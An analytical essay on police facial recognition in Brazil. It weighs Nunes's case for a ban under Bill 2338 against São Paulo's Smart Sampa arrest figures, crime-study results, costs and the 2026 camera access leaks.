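*Mapeando a Vigilância Biométrica*, published on 7 May 2025, gave CESeC's work the backing of a public institution that represents people who cannot afford a lawyer. The group EDHIA also took part, as did Politicrim, which is based at the Catholic university PUCRS in Rio Grande do Sul. The researchers found no common standards between states, poor connections to national databases, and a lack of public reporting and independent audits. They also criticised breaches of the general data protection law and the role of private companies. However, Lannes and Furuya point out that this law exempts data processed for public security and leaves the detailed rules to a separate law.

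Rodrigues quotes the researchers citing international studies of racial bias in facial recognition, which found error rates in some cases 10 to 100 times higher for Black, Indigenous and Asian people than for white people. These ratios don't show how often errors occur. A hundredfold gap could mean one error in 10,000 comparisons for one group and one in a million for the other, or one in 100 and one in 10,000, which would produce far more errors in a crowded station. The studies did not test the systems that Brazilian police use.

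The report claims that more than half of police stops prompted by facial recognition in Brazil resulted in misidentification. Rodrigues quotes this figure without the number of stops, the place or the period. It cannot be based on CESeC's separate list of 24 failures, because calculating a percentage also requires the number of correct stops. A national figure would require police forces to record every stop and its outcome, and the same report criticises them for publishing so little. The figure may therefore come from one system or a short trial, where a handful of stops can produce a high percentage.

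The figure is plausible for a system whose officers stop somebody at every alert, but less plausible as a national average. Lannes and Furuya found at least 1,090 Smart Sampa arrests in roughly the first half of 2025, far more than the 211 people whom São Paulo's police wrongly took to a station in a full year. These numbers leave out people whom officers stopped and released on the street, so they cannot disprove the claim for stops. But without the data behind it, "more than half" is not a usable estimate of Brazil's error rate.

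The best known of the 24 failures is the wrongful stop of João Antônio Trindade Bastos at the Aracaju stadium. It would be hard to find in official data because Sergipe was one of the four states that did not answer the survey. The case became public because Bastos described it online. CESeC's list would probably not include anyone who was wrongly stopped but didn't complain, so 24 is a minimum. The database also has no status for suspended systems, so the team would have to class Sergipe's as finished, in dispute or unknown.

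The researchers called for a national law on facial recognition, common procedures that respect due process, and regular independent audits. They wanted governments to open their contracts and databases to the public and train the officials who use the systems. They also proposed limiting how long biometric data is stored, controlling private operators more tightly, and requiring investigators to get a judge's permission before using information from facial recognition. Court approval would do little for someone in Bastos's position, whom police stop within minutes of an alert. A common procedure could help him more if it required an operator to check the match and officers to explain the stop at once. Audits of every alert and stop would also provide the denominator missing from the claim about misidentifications. The measures Rodrigues lists would regulate police facial recognition, whereas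 Nunes asked the Chamber of Deputies that September for a general ban.

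## The case for a ban and the replies to it

On 30 September 2025 Nunes presented his case against police facial recognition to the Chamber of Deputies committee on PL 2338 (Bill 2338 of 2023), Brazil's proposed general law on artificial intelligence. In his slides, he argued that the technology makes more errors against Black people and residents of poor districts, and that it does not prevent crime. He objected to spending on it in towns that lack basic services and to leaving sensitive data with private suppliers. He also said the bill's exceptions for police were too vague to restrain them.

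### Errors and race

Nunes cited studies from 2025 as evidence that bias persists even as the technology improves, but he did not name them in the slides. Breno de Carvalho Monteiro makes a similar claim about bias in a paper on Smart Sampa (in the conference volume *INTERNET*, edited by Pinto, Guerra and colleagues, 2025), but he relies on two studies from 2018 and 2019. The 2018 study, *Gender Shades*, tested how well commercial software could tell a person's gender from a photograph, which is a different task from finding a face on a watchlist.

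Smart Sampa's own figures are more recent. According to an Agence France-Presse story in Taipei Times (2026), the city's reports show that more than 8% of the people arrested as fugitives in the first year had to be released because of errors. Those released are probably the same 211 people Núcleo Jornalismo counted. If so, there were about 2,600 arrests in total, and the 59 cases of mistaken identity were a little over 2% of them.

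These figures are not broken down by race. Official data omit the race of more than half of the people jailed after Smart Sampa found them. Orlando Morando, the city's security secretary, said that the city does not arrest people based on colour, and the government says the justice system is responsible for the missing data. But the city could test Nunes's claim directly by recording the race of people its own guards detain by mistake and comparing it with an estimate of the racial makeup of the people who walk past the cameras.

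Better algorithms would weaken part of his argument. Suppose the software wrongly flags 10 in every 100,000 Black passers-by and 1 in every 100,000 white ones. A tenfold improvement would cut those rates to 1 and 0.1. Black people would still face ten times the risk, but a government could reasonably argue that the remaining harm was small enough to accept.

Better software would not fix outdated warrants, though, and would find more of the people named in them. In November 2025 armed police burst into a mental health centre in São Paulo during therapy and handcuffed a patient. They held him at a police station for hours, then released him because his warrant was no longer valid.

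A system with a low average error rate can also misidentify the same few people repeatedly. Transparência Brasil describes a woman in Sergipe whom facial recognition mistook for someone else twice at the same event in 2024. Anyone who closely resembles a person on the watchlist may set off alerts at one camera after another.

The city of São Paulo has responded by changing its procedures. Its first transparency report on the programme, *Relatório de Transparência*, lists a higher similarity threshold, checks against the national database of arrest warrants, and sample-based monitoring.

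### The Smart Sampa study

Nunes told the deputies that a study had found no significant change in São Paulo's crime figures. He and Bruno Pantaleão wrote the study, which CESeC published in 2025, but the text of his slide does not name the authors.

According to Monteiro's paper, Pantaleão and Nunes compared police stations in the city of São Paulo with stations in the rest of the state, using official data on thefts, robberies and homicides. To measure police productivity, they also looked at arrests of people caught in the act and arrests on warrants. They studied February 2024 to July 2025 as the period after the programme's introduction. They found no statistically significant effect on any of these measures, and the result held when they left out the towns bordering the capital, where cameras in the city might have pushed crime up or down.

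The method is called difference-in-differences. It uses the change in places without a policy to estimate what would have happened in the place that adopted it. An invented example with monthly robberies shows the calculation:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| City with cameras | 1,000 | 850 | −150 |
| Comparison cities | 800 | 670 | −130 |
| Estimated effect of the cameras | | | −20 |

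The second row suggests that most of the fall in the first would have happened without cameras, so a mayor who used the first row alone to claim that they had prevented 150 robberies a month would probably be overstating their effect. The estimate assumes that, without cameras, robberies in the two groups would have changed by the same amount. Researchers usually check whether the groups followed similar trends beforehand. Pantaleão and Nunes plotted their measures over time to check this and to look for a break after the programme began.

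São Paulo's city government replies to its critics that robberies fell by nearly 15% in 2025. According to Correio da Manhã's *São Paulo registra redução nos índices de crimes* (2026), robberies in the capital fell from 9,180 in January 2025 to 7,419 in January 2026, or 19%. But the state total fell from 15,972 to 12,128, which means that robberies outside the capital fell by 31%. Two months of data cannot measure Smart Sampa's effect, especially as the programme was already running in the first, but they do show that a fall in the capital is not enough to credit the cameras.

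A finding of "no significant change" also doesn't prove that the cameras had no effect. In the invented example, a margin of error of 100 robberies either way would make the result compatible with anything from a fall of 120 a month (12%) to a rise of 80. The city would have good reason to want a 12% fall, yet the study would still report no significant change. Neither the slides nor Monteiro's paper gives the size of the estimates or their margins of error, so readers cannot tell how large an effect the study ruled out.

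Two features of the study's design could also have hidden an effect. The figures in the city's first transparency report begin on 21 November 2024, more than nine months after the study's starting date. If facial recognition produced few alerts before then, the policy was barely operating for about half of the "after" period. The comparison towns may also have had similar technology, because many were joining Muralha Paulista, the state's camera programme. If those cameras also reduced crime, the difference between the capital and the rest of the state would be smaller.

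The study's title combines the slogan that Smart Sampa "watches, but does not protect" with a more careful reference to a lack of evidence. The evidence supports the second better. Still, a city that spends heavily on a programme to reduce crime should be able to show a reduction, and this study is a more serious test than the city's before-and-after figures.

### Arrests and crime rates

The authorities have a strong argument that does not depend on crime rates. The cameras help police serve arrest warrants that judges have issued and that might otherwise go unserved for years. São Paulo credits Smart Sampa with capturing 3,628 fugitives and finding 284 missing people, according to IstoÉ's *Nunes culpa GCM por vazamento de dados do Smart Sampa* (2026).

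Other states report rising totals:

- Bahia has arrested more than 6,400 fugitives with the technology. Pimenta's *RECONHECIMENTO FACIAL AJUDA A PRENDER MAIS DE 6,4 MIL FORAGIDOS NA BAHIA* (2026) gives 2,060 for 2025 and 2,000 for 2026 by mid-October.
- Espírito Santo has made 903 arrests since 2025, as Coutinho reported in September 2026.
- Maranhão made 105 arrests from January to October 2026, against seven in the whole of 2025, according to Jornal Pequeno.

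In a leaflet, the São Paulo city government also reports more than 3,000 arrests of people caught in the act and over 500 answered emergency calls from victims of domestic violence (Prefeitura de São Paulo, 2025). Residents may value these results even if the robbery rate stays the same. Morando also argues that nobody remained in prison by mistake, because the city released the people it had wrongly detained.

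Some support comes from outside government. Alan Fernandes, a member of the Fórum Brasileiro de Segurança Pública, told Brasil de Fato that Smart Sampa was a good tool if society and oversight bodies watched it closely, but he called the "prisometer", the city's public arrest counter, political marketing. Carvalho (2026) argues in *O QUE OS CASES DE SUCESSO EM SEGURANÇA TÊM EM COMUM*, a note for the think tank Instituto Millenium, that security technology is necessary but not sufficient.

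Arrest totals measure how often police caught somebody with the help of the cameras, while crime rates measure how often people became victims. Police can make thousands of extra arrests without reducing crime if the people they arrest were no longer offending, or if others take their place. Cameras could also deter crime without producing any arrests. The totals therefore cannot refute Pantaleão and Nunes's findings on robbery, theft and homicide.

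The benefit of an arrest also depends on what the warrant was for. Nearly half of the fugitives Smart Sampa found owed child support, according to a critical report cited by Agence France-Presse. In Espírito Santo, the cameras helped police arrest 230 such debtors, according to Santoro's *Câmeras nas ruas e nos ônibus ajudam a identificar 230 devedores* (2026). Brazilian courts can jail people who owe child support to make them pay. These arrests may help children get the money they are owed, but there is little reason to expect the arrests to reduce robbery.

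The city claimed more than 1,600 captured fugitives by August 2025, but Pantaleão and Nunes found no significant rise in warrant arrests compared with the rest of the state. Police might have caught many of the same people by other means, or warrant arrests may also have risen elsewhere, perhaps with the help of Muralha Paulista. The city cannot use the full total as a measure of what the cameras achieved without knowing how many of those arrests would not have happened otherwise.

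Coutinho (2026), in *Reconhecimento facial já ajudou a prender 40 foragidos de outros estados*, reported 104 alerts for out-of-state fugitives in Espírito Santo in 2026 and 40 arrests. As in Feira de Santana, the alerts that led to no arrest were not necessarily false.

### Cost and private suppliers

Smart Sampa costs about R$10 million a month, or roughly R$200 million from July 2024 to March 2026. In that period the city reported about 7,000 arrests of fugitives and people caught in the act, an average cost of around R$29,000 per arrest. This figure is rough because the cameras have other uses and police would have made some of the arrests without them.

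Nunes's examples of towns with poor sanitation or schools without internet access make a stronger case against particular purchases than against the technology everywhere. São Paulo can afford both cameras and basic services more easily than a small town in Goiás can. Congress could address the cost argument by restricting the use of budget amendments or requiring an evaluation before a town buys a system.

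In 2019 Nunes was concerned with how open suppliers were, not with their nationality. His objection had shifted somewhat by 2025, when he warned that the technology strengthened foreign companies and left Brazilian data subject to foreign rules and interests. The chain of suppliers can also be long, as in the Paraná school system. According to SC Media, Innovatrics supplied the software there as a subcontractor of another company, Valid, and the software's controls could have allowed each pupil's data to be stored for 14 years.

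Governments can write contracts that give auditors access and limit how long suppliers keep data, but they need the expertise to enforce those terms. Transparência Brasil says that in Goiás several new companies with no notable expertise won contracts worth millions, usually without competitive bidding.

### The security failures of October and November 2026

Nunes had also warned about leaks. On 20 October 2026 the news portal UOL revealed that the logins and passwords of 181 Smart Sampa users had been in a public online repository for about 11 months. The repository also held data on more than 6,000 security agents. Crobelatti (2026) reported in *Conselho Nacional de Direitos Humanos pede suspensão do Smart Sampa* that the material gave outsiders access to more than 58,000 cameras, some of them in nurseries, schools and hospitals. Outsiders could also look up names, taxpayer numbers and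 number plates, and enter data into the system.

Mayor Ricardo Nunes blamed a municipal guard the city had dismissed and denied any structural flaw. IstoÉ reports that he said there was no record of misuse, and that the city already knew about the exposed material and was watching it to catch intruders. But UOL's journalists said they had viewed camera images. The lack of recorded misuse is also weak reassurance, because predictable, shared passwords make it hard to identify who used an account.

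Within weeks, a second failure left 17,000 cameras belonging to partner companies accessible without a password for five days, according to Antonelli (2026) in *Segunda brecha em um mês expõe 17 mil câmeras no Smart Sampa*. The city denied that the links were public and blamed a leak. Alves (2026) reports in *Prefeitura de SP abre investigação sobre vazamento de dados sigilosos* that the city opened an investigation.

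These failures support Nunes's general warning but differ somewhat from the attacks on biometric databases he described. The October reports describe exposed passwords, personal data and video, and the mayor blamed a public employee rather than a supplier. If the city had switched off facial recognition but kept its cameras, outsiders could still have watched the schools. Two-factor authentication would have addressed that problem more directly than a ban on face matching.

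Facial recognition can still make stolen access more dangerous. When Morando demonstrated Smart Sampa to reporters, he uploaded a photograph of himself and within seconds had images showing him in locations across the city. An intruder could use the same function to follow a journalist. A government could use it to identify protesters, which is another of the risks in Nunes's slides. Stronger passwords would protect against the intruder but not against misuse by authorized users.

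In October 2026, the National Human Rights Council, a federal body, asked São Paulo's state prosecutors to seek Smart Sampa's suspension, preserve the system's records and pursue collective damages. It also recommended a civil inquiry and a lawsuit against the city. The council said that anyone with the credentials could have located particular people, including police officers travelling home and lawyers or journalists at work.

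The request was not an order to switch the system off. The council relied on its own 2025 resolution on facial recognition, which requires security measures and supervision. Its reasons concern the security failure, not racial errors or crime rates, and Crobelatti's report does not mention Nunes or CESeC.

### The exceptions in article 13

PL 2338 sorts AI systems by risk. It prohibits those with "excessive risk" and allows "high-risk" systems if their operators meet extra requirements. According to the text in Nunes's slides, article 13 prohibits real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible places, but police may use it when "strictly necessary" to prevent a concrete threat, or to locate a crime victim or a specific person suspected of a serious crime. Another exception covers missing people.

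Nunes objected that the bill did not define "strictly necessary" or "serious crime", and that it did not require a separate law to regulate police use. He also thought the exceptions would release police from the ban without clearly placing them under the rules for high-risk systems. A technology banned from general use as too dangerous could then face fewer checks than a less dangerous one.

The quoted wording is vague, but it would still rule out much of what police do now if courts read it strictly. Somebody who owes child support is not a suspect in a serious crime, and a permanent search for everyone with an open warrant is hard to describe as exceptional. On this reading, Smart Sampa's watchlist would have to be far shorter.

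In December 2025, Transparência Brasil and its allies wrote that the exceptions in the Senate's text covered every current use of facial recognition in Brazilian policing. That can be true only if police may use the technology to serve ordinary warrants, which the wording in Nunes's slides does not clearly allow. The organisations cite item VII of article 13, while Nunes quoted item IV, so they may have been using different versions of the bill. If the exceptions do cover ordinary warrants, defining "serious crime" would not solve the problem, because police would not need to rely on that phrase.

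### A general ban or strict conditions

Nunes's first demand was for Congress to reconsider the police exception. He described a general prohibition as the most responsible course, given the seriousness of the technology's effects. The same slide also asked Congress to:

- make any exceptional use depend on a specific law with strong safeguards;
- apply the requirements for high-risk systems, including continuous impact assessment, independent audits, human supervision and a way to contest decisions;
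- give the data protection authority, the National Justice Council, ombudsmen and human rights councils a role in oversight;
- require periodic reviews, technical reports and published performance figures.

These demands are consistent if the conditions are a fallback, or if the ban applies only until Congress passes a specific law. Nunes did not say which he meant. The demands conflict if he wants a permanent ban with no exceptions, because there would be no police systems to audit. This matters in negotiations because deputies could adopt the safeguards, say they had answered his concerns, and let police keep using facial recognition.

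Nunes's arguments about unequal error rates and crime reduction support strict conditions at least as much as a ban, because audits could reveal the unequal error rates and published figures could show whether a system fails to reduce crime. His argument that mass identification threatens privacy, protest and free movement supports a ban more strongly, because accurate and well-audited software could still track a crowd. Supporters of a ban would have to accept losing some benefits, such as help in finding missing people.

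São Paulo already does a little of what the fallback requires. The second transparency report from the Prefeitura de São Paulo included its operating procedure and an updated data protection impact report. But the city wrote these documents about its own programme, and they did not prevent the password leak. An independent auditor with access to the system would have had a better chance of finding the leak.

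### The bill after Nunes's testimony

In late 2025, the bill's rapporteur in the Chamber, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, called the Senate's text "too restrictive" and said that limits on facial recognition would affect essential sectors such as public security. The coalition that included Transparência Brasil replied on 18 December, asking him to add control mechanisms and limits, which was closer to Nunes's fallback than to a general ban.

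In July 2026, the Chamber could vote on a facial recognition bill the following week, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Câmara pode votar projeto sobre reconhecimento facial na próxima semana* (2026). Being on the agenda did not guarantee a vote, and it is not evidence that PL 2338 had advanced.

The data protection authority's August 2026 order against Paraná's schools shows that existing law can stop some uses without a new statute. The authority found facial recognition unnecessary and disproportionate for taking attendance because less invasive methods were available. The data protection law's exemption for public security would make this reasoning harder to apply to police. Transparência Brasil argues that the law's basic principles, including necessity and accountability, still apply to public security, and says the authority accepted this view in a 2023 technical note.

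Supporters of the technology wanted to expand its use. Prodam, São Paulo's municipal technology company, was offering Smart Sampa to other Brazilian cities. During the 2026 presidential campaign, candidate Flávio Bolsonaro proposed a national version called Smart Brasil.
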